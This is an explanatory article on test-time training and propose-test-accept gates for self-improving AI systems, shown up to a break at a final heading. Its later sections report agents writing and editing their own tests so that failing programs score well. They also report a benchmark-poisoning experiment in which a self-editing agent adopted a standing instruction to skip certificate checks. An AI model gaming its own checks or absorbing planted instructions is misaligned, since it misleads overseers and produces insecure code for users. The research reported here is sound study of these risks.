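# Test-time training and the propose-test-accept cycle

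## What are test-time training and the propose-test-accept cycle?

Test-time training is a family of machine-learning methods that change some of a model's weights while the model is in use. A propose-test-accept cycle is a loop that generates a candidate change to a system, scores it, and keeps it only if the score passes a rule. Researchers class both as self-improvement, and they are easy to confuse because both change a system after it is built. But most test-time training doesn't test its updates, so every update takes effect whether or not it helped.

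### Frozen weights

Ordinarily, a model doesn't change after release. A neural network consists of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the outputs are useful. It uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on some piece of data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

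From the loss, a program can work out the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate η, often a small number such as 0.001, sets the length of the step. If the step is short enough, the loss on that piece of data falls by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient. So a gradient step almost always lowers the loss on the data used to compute it. It may not help on other data, and a model can steadily improve on its training data while getting worse at the task it is meant to do. Researchers therefore also measure the loss on held-out data, which the model never trains on.

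Inference, the use of a trained model to produce outputs, normally doesn't change the model's weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that praising a chatbot mid-conversation does nothing to its weights, and that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading notes from a separate database. The article also gives reasons for keeping the weights fixed. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and if user feedback changed the weights directly, hostile users could train a model into bad behavior. Both concerns also apply to test-time training.

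### Changing the weights during use

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines test-time training as a weight update that happens in deployment, depends on the current query or session, and needs no separate training phase with prepared data. Suppose a user gives a model a long technical manual. The system splits the manual into chunks, has the model predict each chunk word by word, computes the loss on those predictions, and takes a gradient step before moving to the next chunk. By the end, the weights have shifted towards the manual's vocabulary and phrasing. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the manual's own next words serve as the targets.

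The inner loss is the quantity that the update reduces, and the system computes it without access to the correct answer to the user's actual problem. The fast weights are the weights that the update changes, usually a small part of the model, while the slow weights keep the values they had before use. The manual is the source data. Independent data is anything outside the manual that could show whether the update helps elsewhere.

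Pasting the manual into the model's context looks much the same from the outside. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) calls this "reading" and reserves "writing" for keeping the weight update. A model that has only read the manual loses it once the text leaves the context window, but writing leaves a trace in the weights. This is much of writing's appeal for long documents and long-running agents, where keeping the whole history in attention takes a lot of computation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A language model's internal cache of processed text changes with every word, but the survey doesn't count this as learning because it is part of ordinary inference.

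A system can also get better results at inference by sampling more answers, for example by generating many solutions to a math problem and returning the most common one. Niu and colleagues call this test-time scaling. It uses more computation and typically keeps nothing from the process after returning the answer. Some systems combine test-time scaling with test-time training by using the majority answer as a training target.

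Scheduled fine-tuning also uses deployment data to change weights, as when a company collects a month of conversations and trains its next release on them. The model that held those conversations does not improve. Niu and colleagues classify such cases as training because the improvement comes only through a later, offline process. Their broader term, test-time learning, includes test-time training as well as changes to prompts and external memory.

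There are two kinds of test-time training. Some methods run a short training job on a single input or task before answering it. Others build the update into the network using fast-weight layers, such as TTT layers, whose weights change as the model processes a sequence.

### A program edit that has to pass

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built autoresearch, a compact example of the propose-test-accept cycle in which an AI agent edits a program that trains a small language model. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a blog post about the project, the program trains a model for exactly five minutes after each edit, and the system then measures the model's loss on validation text in bits per byte. The system keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the previous version. The cycle repeats about twelve times an hour.

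The gate is the step that compares the candidate with the current version and decides whether to keep it. Fortune (2026) reported a two-day run in which an agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. The low success rate did little harm because each failed edit took five minutes to test and the gate then discarded it. Without the gate, the agent would have kept all 700 edits, each built on the last.

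Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11 percent faster. This was a useful extra check because, with 700 attempts judged by a single score, a few edits could pass by luck, and those would be unlikely to help a different model.

A gradient step is a much better-directed proposal than an agent's guess because it is calculated to reduce the inner loss, and this makes it more tempting to skip the acceptance test. But the step's direction is only useful if reducing the inner loss also improves the result we want. Autoresearch directly measures what Karpathy wanted, better prediction after five minutes of training, on held-out text. Test-time training instead lowers a proxy loss on the same data that produced the update. A designer can combine the two ideas by testing a weight update before accepting it, but this requires extra computation and something to test on.

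### How long an update lasts

If nothing screens the updates, the harm a bad one can do depends largely on how long it lasts. The shortest lifetime is one input. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted an image classifier by taking ten gradient steps on a picture, making one prediction, and then resetting the fast weights to their starting values. A bad update could therefore spoil only one answer.

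The next lifetime is one session, meaning a document, a conversation or an agent's run at a task. The fast weights carry over from each chunk to the next and are reset at the end of the session. This suits fast-weight layers, which can work as memory only if their updates persist from one word to the next. An early mistake can affect everything that follows it until the reset.

An update can also be permanent, so that whatever the weights have learned carries over to later users and tasks. Niu and colleagues call updates with a limited lifetime episodic and permanent ones continual. They say that short intervals between resets stop errors from spreading, while long intervals let the system reuse more of its experience. They also warn that information specific to one user may leak into other contexts.

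How long the weight updates last is a separate choice from the training method. Sun and colleagues also tried an online version of their classifier, which takes one gradient step per image and carries the weights forward. On corrupted images, it generally beat the version with resets. They stated that the online version assumes successive images come from the same source or from one that changes smoothly. Old updates are then relevant to new images, but if the source changes abruptly, the model still carries adjustments made for the earlier images.

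### A short history

The idea of weights that change during use is more than thirty years old. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) described a pair of networks in which the first learns to produce weight changes for the second. The second network's weights can change very quickly and act as a short-term memory. An earlier conference paper, *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991), tested the method on a simulated parking task. A driver parks in one of three slots, leaves for an unpredictable time, and needs to know where the car is on returning, while distracting signals arrive throughout. The system solved the task within 6,000 time steps, storing the answer as a strong temporary connection between the question "where is my car?" and the right slot.

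This design takes no gradient steps during use. Ordinary training shapes the first network, which then computes the changes directly. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that this scheme is formally equivalent to a simplified version of self-attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another in today's language models.

A second line of work did use gradient steps. In dynamic evaluation, a language model keeps training on a text while it is being tested on it. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, credit the idea to Mikolov and colleagues (2010) and develop it much further. Their system splits the text into segments, which are five words long in the word-level experiments. It scores the model on each segment, takes one gradient step on that segment, and moves to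 the next with the new weights.

Perplexity, the standard measure here, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each point, so lower is better. Dynamic evaluation reduced a strong model's perplexity from 57.7 to 51.1 on Penn Treebank, a benchmark of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and from 66.1 to 44.3 on WikiText-2, whose Wikipedia articles run in their original order. Two years later, *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) extended the method to Transformer-XL, a newer type of model based on attention.

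These gains are valid because the model always predicts a segment before training on it. But they are measured over the whole run, and any single update could have made the next segment harder to predict and still been kept. Krause and colleagues also noted that a model could apply the procedure to text it had generated, which would make patterns in that text more likely to recur. They presented this as a possible benefit because it could make the output more consistent. The same effect could also make the model repeat its mistakes.

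The name test-time training comes from an image-classification paper by Sun and colleagues, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. Their method trains the model on the same input it is about to classify, whereas dynamic evaluation trains a model on text it has already predicted, in the hope of better predicting what comes next.

### A place among self-improvement methods

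By 2026 this had become one topic in a very large literature. Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers on AI self-improvement from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. The system may improve its behavior in deployment, its weights through a training phase, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself. Validation ranges from a person reviewing each change to no human review.

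Test-time training belongs to the deployment group, the largest of the four with 393 papers, but it sits at the edge of that group, between offline training and methods that revise an answer while the weights stay frozen. Chen and colleagues count 87 papers on test-time training and say the topic is growing fast. The count is rough because a single annotator classified the papers, largely with keyword rules, and about one in seven papers in the batch that supplied those 87 is peripheral to the subject. The survey's map also includes well-known propose-test-accept systems such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for new algorithms, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code.

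In their survey, Chen and colleagues define a self-improving system as one that helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where an evaluator determines what "better" means. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's unaided judgment of itself, the weakest, and observe that demonstrated gains tend to follow this ranking.

It is hard to say what the evaluator is in most test-time training. A gradient step lowers the inner loss almost by construction, so a lower inner loss is poor evidence that the model improved. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this directly with two identical copies of a language model. Both processed the same chunk of model-generated text, but only one kept the resulting update. That copy predicted the chunk better and the next passage of human-written text worse. Yet the same kind of update, learned from human-written books,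 improved prediction on average. It is therefore unclear what makes an update an improvement when no step tests it.

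## How does a propose-test-accept system decide which changes to keep?

In a propose-test-accept system, someone writes the test before the search starts, and this test determines what counts as an improvement. Two systems from 2025, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, run this cycle on a much larger scale than autoresearch. Both also keep many versions besides the current best.

### AlphaEvolve

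Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve to search for better algorithms. The user supplies a program that runs, even if it is crude, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The user also writes a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) gives the example of searching for the largest possible graph with a given property. The function runs the evolved code to produce a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns its size as the score.

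In each cycle, the system draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration. A language model receives these programs and their scores and outputs a diff, which lists passages to find in the parent and the code to replace them with. The system applies the diff, runs the scoring function on the resulting child, and adds the child to the database. The cycle changes only the program's code and leaves the language model's weights fixed, although some later systems combine this kind of search with weight updates.

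Testing one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing time. To avoid wasting that time on a broken program, the user can run the harder tests only on candidates that do well on the easier ones. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity.

The pseudocode in the AlphaEvolve paper stores every scored child, although a caption mentions only "promising solutions". *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a stricter filter that returns only correct, top-scoring programs to the database. Either way, the database holds many programs, and two techniques from evolutionary computing keep them varied. MAP-Elites groups programs by a trait such as length and keeps the best in each group. The other technique divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. A program that scores below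 the record but works differently can therefore stay in the database and become the parent of a better one.

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a way to multiply two 4×4 complex-valued matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. They also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known construction on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. These results are fairly easy to trust because checking such a solution takes far less work than finding it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type and reports that it matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's own models.

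Few tasks come with such a good test. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments, and even in mathematics the test can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves a program that the user supplies, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves the agent that does the programming. The latter is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores instead.

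A run starts with one coding agent, which is a frozen language model with a small codebase that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature, and adds that feature to its code to create a child. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.

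A child agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't outscore its parent. Its score matters later, when the system chooses the next parent. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, those that already have many children are less likely, and no agent's chance falls to zero. An unremarkable agent can therefore become an ancestor of the best one many iterations later.

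After 80 iterations, performance had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing code repositories, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues got worse results from a version with no archive, which always built on the most recent agent, and from a version in which the original agent did all the editing. Because the same benchmark guided the search and measured the result, luck may account for part of the gain. But the new features also helped with other models and benchmarks, which luck wouldn't explain.

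The design assumes that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that relies less on this assumption and guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole family line.

### The gate as a rule

In its simplest form, the gate is a single inequality:

accept c′ if s(c′) > s(c) + m

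Here c is the current version, c′ is the candidate, s is the measured score and m is a margin. Autoresearch sets the margin to zero and counts a lower loss as a higher score. If the margin is positive, the system keeps a candidate only when it scores clearly higher than the current version. A negative margin lets the system also keep candidates that score slightly lower, which can make sense when the scores are noisy.

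A system with a gate gets four things from it:

- **A comparison.** Both versions face the same test, so "better" means better than what the system already has.
- **A record.** The stored versions and scores let someone trace a later fault to the change that caused it.
- **A way to refuse.** A bad proposal costs only the time spent testing it.
- **A way to go back.** The current version stays intact during the test, and an archive extends this to every earlier version it holds.

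### How luck passes the gate

The gate relies only on measured scores, which vary by chance. Suppose the current version and 20 candidates each have a 50 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and the current version scored 50 on a 100-question test. The standard deviation of a candidate's score is then 5 points. Each candidate has about a 46 percent chance of scoring above 50, and the best of the 20 will score about 59 on average, even though it is no better than the current version.

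The false gain can also block real ones. If the system now records 59 as the score to beat, a candidate whose true accuracy is 55 percent will fail about four times in five.

Requiring a margin of improvement filters out more useless candidates, but it also rejects more good ones. If the gate requires more than 60 correct answers, a useless candidate passes less than 2 percent of the time. The chance that at least one passes is still about 30 percent if 20 useless candidates are tested, and 97 percent if 200 are. The gate would also reject a candidate with a real 5-point advantage about 87 percent of the time. A longer test reduces both errors, but halving the noise takes four times as many questions.

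If a system tests each round of edits on the same questions and the proposer builds on the edits that scored well, later edits can come to suit those particular questions. The measured score then overstates the true score, even without an unusually lucky draw.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the damage from greedy acceptance, the common practice of keeping any change that raises the score. Small Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, solved grade-school math problems while another model proposed edits to their prompt. The same 40 questions were used in every round to decide whether to keep an edit, and a separate set of 120 questions showed whether each accepted edit had helped. When no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100 percent brought no improvement on the separate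 questions. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest finished with the same accuracy it started with.

### A test that allows repeated looks

A system that waits for stronger evidence must decide when to stop testing. An ordinary significance test fixes the number of questions in advance. If the system instead keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it looks good, it will accept useless changes far more often than the test's stated error rate.

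PACE, ZayxShawn's alternative, stays valid however often one looks. It gives the current version and the candidate the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The remaining questions become bets on the candidate. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of E = 1 and updates it after each one:

E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

Here w is 1 if only the candidate was right and 0 if only the current version was right, and λ is the share of wealth at stake. With λ at 0.5, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate once the wealth, E, reaches 1/α, which is 20 when the permitted error rate α is 5 percent. Eight straight wins are enough, and a candidate with one loss needs ten wins. If the question budget runs out first, the gate rejects the candidate.

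If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, so expected wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 to one in twenty, no matter when testing stops.

To test whether PACE also keeps real improvements, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would produce a large gain. Over five runs on each of two models, PACE accepted that edit and no others, using about 18 percent fewer test questions than greedy acceptance. Greedy acceptance also found the edit, but 30 to 42 percent of the changes it kept were false improvements. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods reached the same accuracy. On the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points on average and greedy acceptance gained 54, with much more variation between runs for greedy acceptance.

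PACE's caution makes it miss some of the available improvement when gains are smaller. With a milder handicap, it recovered 14 of the 18 available points, while greedy acceptance recovered all 18. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in the main comparisons, so much of the benefit seems to come from requiring paired evidence rather than from PACE's specific test. These results all come from one family of small models, in a loop that edits only prompts.

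PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so at a 5 percent error rate, 200 useless candidates could still produce up to ten false acceptances on average. The theorem also doesn't cover the proposer's gradual adaptation to the same 40 questions, which ZayxShawn treats as something to check by experiment.

### Limiting errors over a whole run

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) addresses both gaps with a gate called TRUST. The gate limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted updates that make the system worse by at least a chosen tolerance. It starts with an error budget and allocates part of it to each candidate. As it accepts more updates, it can use a looser test, because one mistake among ten acceptances is a smaller share than one among two. It also requires stronger evidence from questions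 likely to be repeats.

A language model assesses each candidate beforehand and gives promising ones more of the budget. Its judgment affects how many improvements the gate accepts, but the guarantee holds even if that judgment is poor.

Gao and colleagues compared gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, each with two language models. Every run lasted 30 rounds, and they repeated each setting five times. They used 200 examples for validation and another 300 to measure the true result.

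| Average over six settings | Greedy | TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted updates that brought no improvement | 45.59% | 2.78% |
| Largest fall from an earlier peak | 4.96 points | 0.05 points |
| Final gain | 23.6 points | 24.8 points |

The greedy gate's final gain was only about a point below TRUST's on average, and higher in two of the six settings, even though nearly half of the updates it accepted were useless or harmful. It also accepted 38 to 60 percent of the truly better candidates, while TRUST accepted 11 to 21 percent. In these experiments, greedy acceptance mainly made progress less steady. PACE, which Gao and colleagues also tested, gained about 22.4 points on average. Two gates designed to prevent even a single false acceptance over the whole run were too strict to be useful, as one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all runs.

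TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its measured performance. With the settings in the main experiment, it allows up to 30 percent of accepted updates, in expectation, to lower performance by 10 points or more. The guarantee also holds only if the correction for reused questions is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right size from data. In one setting, removing the correction raised the share of accepted updates that were useless or harmful from 10 to 23 percent.

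### Tests that the agent writes itself

PACE and TRUST both assume the questions come from outside the system. In open-ended work, an agent often writes its own tests, because a person can't produce a new specification after every edit. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with seven language models, each of which wrote programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, the model could edit both the program and the tests that scored it, while a hidden evaluation under slightly different game conditions measured the program's real performance.

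All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the final programs played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5's program passed all its own tests but lost Pong 21–0. Some models never found a workable strategy, while others found one and later removed it in an edit, which their tests didn't detect. Guo and colleagues stress that a program can score well on its own tests and still play badly without deliberate cheating, because the program and its tests can share the same mistaken assumption.

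They give a simple inequality for how much any gate can do with such evidence:

P(reject a good candidate) + P(accept a bad one) ≥ 1 − d

The quantity d measures, from 0 to 1, how much the visible evidence differs between when the program improved and when it got worse. If the agent's test results look the same in both cases, d is 0 and the gate can do no better than a coin toss.

SEAL adds a gate based on a hidden test that the agent can't write or inspect. The gate compares the candidate's score with the current version's, allows a small drop, and restores the old program and its tests after a larger one. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted the change. On Breakout, where the human reference score is 30.5, Gemini-3-Flash's average score rose from 7.9 without a gate to 30.0 with SEAL. Showing agents their hidden test scores lowered the average for five of six models, although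 each figure comes from three runs and some of the runs differ widely.

In a smaller comparison that gave every method the same number of proposals, the average Breakout score was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with a gate that used only the agent's own tests and could restore old versions, and 15.4 with SEAL. Much of the benefit in this comparison therefore came from being able to reject changes or undo them, even with a flawed test. The hidden test also made mistakes. In one run, it accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 while its real score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8.

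Outside tests also fail to catch problems they don't measure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in the benchmark of a self-editing agent system. The tasks used self-signed security certificates, and in response the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

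### Why no automatic gate can avoid both errors

A gate can mistakenly accept a change that isn't an improvement or reject one that is. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate can avoid both mistakes for every possible candidate. They assume that the gate is a program that always finishes and returns an answer. A candidate can be any program, including one that runs the gate's own code, and can run for any length of time. Whether it counts as an improvement depends only on what it does, not on how its code is written.

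The proof constructs a candidate that defeats the gate. Give a program a true score of 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and a true score of 0 otherwise. The current program p outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate q first runs the gate V on the pair (p, q) to find out whether the gate would accept it, and then does the opposite of what the answer calls for:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no improvement, and the gate was wrong to accept it.
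- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is an improvement, and the gate was wrong to reject it.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can run a test on itself, as q does. Because the gate always finishes, q always finishes too.

Making the gate random doesn't help, even if it is allowed to err up to a third of the time on each candidate. Requiring it to find only one improvement in a list of proposals doesn't help either. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. A gate can easily avoid just one of the errors. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. The Gödel machine is a more useful example. It accepts a change only with a proof, so it never accepts a bad one, but it necessarily misses infinitely many good ones.

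The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't establish how often a real gate would meet such a candidate. It also doesn't cover gates that consult a person, because a person isn't a computable procedure. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide nontrivial questions about what other programs do.

### What a time limit restores

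The impossibility no longer holds when evaluation has limits. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit on generating each one. The gate can then run every candidate to the limit and pick one that scores higher than the current version. It never accepts a false improvement in this limited score, and it always finds a real one if the proposals include one. The self-referential candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it times out and scores 0.

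However, these guarantees cover only the limited score, and Moser and colleagues show how far it can diverge from the true score. In one example, a program solves ten tasks correctly but always exceeds the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its limited score is 0. Each update then makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was still too slow. The gate accepts every update because the limited score rises by one each time. After five updates, the limited score is 5, but the true score has fallen from 10 to 5.

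Nobody in this example is trying to fool the gate, and the gate applies its own measure correctly. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one, which would reveal the lost tasks. They do not settle how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of the longer tests.

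## How does a model train itself on one input or one task?

Every gate described so far needs a score. A model that adapts to a single photograph or puzzle usually has none, because scoring an answer requires the correct answer, which the model is supposed to find. It still needs a loss to take a gradient step, so each method computes its inner loss from a substitute for the correct answer. The substitute largely determines when the training helps and how it goes wrong.

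### A made-up task on the same input

Sun and colleagues trained their image classifier on a task that needs no human labels. A program rotates the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. The correct answer is the angle the program used.

The network has the shape of a Y. Its early layers extract features from the picture and pass them to two branches, one of which names the object while the other names the angle. Before release, the whole network trains on labeled photographs with a loss that adds the two tasks together. At test time only the rotation loss is available, and the update changes only the shared early layers:

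θₑ′ = θₑ − η ∇ℓₛ(x)

Here x is the picture, ℓₛ is the rotation loss and θₑ stands for the weights of the shared layers. The branch that names the object keeps its weights but now receives different features. The standard version takes its ten steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the picture and resets the shared layers after the prediction.

Part of the benefit comes from the extra training before release. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs that researchers collected to imitate an older benchmark, an ordinary classifier had an error rate of 17.4 percent. Training on both tasks and then keeping the weights fixed lowered the error to 16.7 percent, and test-time training lowered it further to 15.9 percent. The gains were much larger on artificially damaged pictures. On the most heavily damaged images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the online version of test-time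 training more than tripled accuracy for many types of damage.

In a small test on video frames, test-time training with the rotation task raised accuracy from 66.7 to 77.8 percent on ships and from 15.5 to 21.6 percent on dogs, but left it at 70.2 percent on airplanes. Most of the airplane pictures that Sun and colleagues inspected had black margins on two sides, which reveal the angle. A plane in an empty sky can also look right at any angle, even to a person. The network learns little about an object from a task that is trivial or impossible. Across 75 test sets, the training helped more when the gradients of the classification and rotation losses pointed in similar directions. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for simpler models, this condition is sufficient for the training to help.

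This design is now mostly of historical interest, but later methods use the same idea with other made-up tasks. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), for example, uses reconstruction, in which the network fills in hidden parts of the image. This task makes sense even for images with no obvious right way up.

### The model's own confidence

A rotation task needs a second branch, which has to exist before release. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, removed this requirement by training an existing classifier to be more confident. Their inner loss is the entropy of the prediction:

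H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over the possible classes c, and p(c) is the probability the model gives to each. With two classes and natural logarithms, a 60–40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 95–5 prediction has 0.20. Wang and colleagues chose this loss because confident predictions were more often correct on damaged images. But the formula does not include the true class, so if the model gives "cat" a probability of 60 percent, lowering the entropy pushes the model towards "cat" whatever the picture shows.

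With a single picture, the model could reach zero entropy simply by putting all the probability on its first guess. Tent therefore lowers the average entropy over a batch of 64 or 128 pictures. It also changes very few weights, all of them in the normalization layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a steady scale. Each of these layers performs two operations:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β

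Tent adapts a model's normalization layers, which center and rescale a signal x using its mean μ and standard deviation σ, then apply a learned scale γ and shift β. It recomputes μ and σ from the incoming pictures and takes gradient steps on γ and β, which make up less than 1 percent of the model's weights. Tent keeps adapting without a reset for as long as pictures arrive, and the update from one batch first affects the predictions for the next.

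On the most damaged version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, Tent cut error from 40.8 percent to 14.3 percent. Recomputing μ and σ, which uses no loss, accounted for most of the drop, cutting error to 17.3 percent on its own. Minimizing entropy helped more on damaged ImageNet pictures, where error was 49.9 percent with recomputing alone and 44.0 percent with the full method.

Tent uses the model's confidence as a guide, which helps only if confident predictions tend to be right, and it failed when the model started out mostly wrong. A classifier trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3 percent of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8 percent. When a classifier trained on house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, Tent cut the error from 18.2 to 10.0 percent.

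Several later methods choose more carefully what to learn from. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, reports that training on high-entropy pictures can hurt, and that this finding led to EATA, a method that updates only on pictures whose entropy is below a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes another successor, MEMO, which averages the model's predictions over several altered copies of an image and lowers the entropy of that average. Niu and colleagues list methods that go beyond normalization layers to adapt the prompt, the input itself, small added modules or every weight in the model.

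### The task's own solved examples

Some tasks, such as the visual puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), come with a few solved examples. Each ARC puzzle shows two to seven pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) turned each puzzle into a small training set. Suppose a puzzle has four solved input-output pairs. The system hides the output of the fourth, shows the model the first three, and trains it to produce the missing grid. It then repeats this for each of the other pairs. These leave-one-out tasks have the same form as the real question, but their answers are known.

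Four practice tasks are too few, so the system also makes altered copies of them by rotating and flipping the grids, swapping the colors, and shuffling the order of the examples. It applies the same change to inputs and outputs so that a consistent rule still connects them. This gives up to 250 practice tasks per puzzle. The model reads each grid as text and trains with the ordinary language-model loss, computed on the outputs of the visible examples as well as the hidden one.

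The fast weights here are a low-rank adapter, often called LoRA, which is a cheap way to change a large model. Instead of rewriting a weight matrix W, the system leaves it fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 128, which Akyürek and colleagues used, B is 4,000 by 128 and A is 128 by 4,000, so training adjusts only about 1 million numbers. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The system trains a separate adapter for each puzzle, making two passes over the practice tasks. Training and answering took about seven minutes per puzzle on one A100 graphics processor.

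Using a model with 1 billion parameters, Akyürek and colleagues tested each part of their method by removing it. The full method solved 29 of 80 puzzles, about six times as many as the same model solved without test-time training.

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the visible examples | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Separate input-output pairs instead of leave-one-out tasks | 18 |
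| No transformed copies | 13 |

The two largest drops in performance came from changes to the practice data. Much of the method's success therefore depends on a person knowing that a rotated ARC puzzle is still a valid ARC puzzle, and few other tasks have such a convenient way to make valid practice examples.

On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. This comparison includes a voting step, in which the model solves several rotated and flipped versions of the puzzle, reverses those changes in its answers and picks the most common one, so the weight updates don't account for the whole gain. Applying the same procedure to a stronger model from another team gave 53.0 percent. Adding a system that writes programs raised the score to 61.9 percent, close to the human average of 60.2. On a set of hidden puzzles, the combined system scored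 47.5 percent. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, and acknowledge that they tuned their settings on 80 of the public ones.

General-purpose models have since passed these scores. Akyürek and colleagues list 82.8 percent for OpenAI's o3 on the public puzzles in their own comparison. Research on training for individual puzzles continues, for instance in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), but the older experiments are now most useful for comparing the same model with and without the updates.

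The approach also works without rotations. Akyürek and colleagues tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal tasks, giving their model ten solved examples of each. Accuracy was 50.5 percent with the examples in the prompt and 57.8 percent after training on them as leave-one-out tasks. Training raised accuracy by at least 2 points on twelve tasks and lowered it by at least 2 points on two. On one of those two, evaluating true-or-false expressions, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 80.4 percent. The method has no way to catch such a drop, because it keeps the adapter for the whole task regardless of how the adapter affects the answers.

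### Agreement among sampled answers

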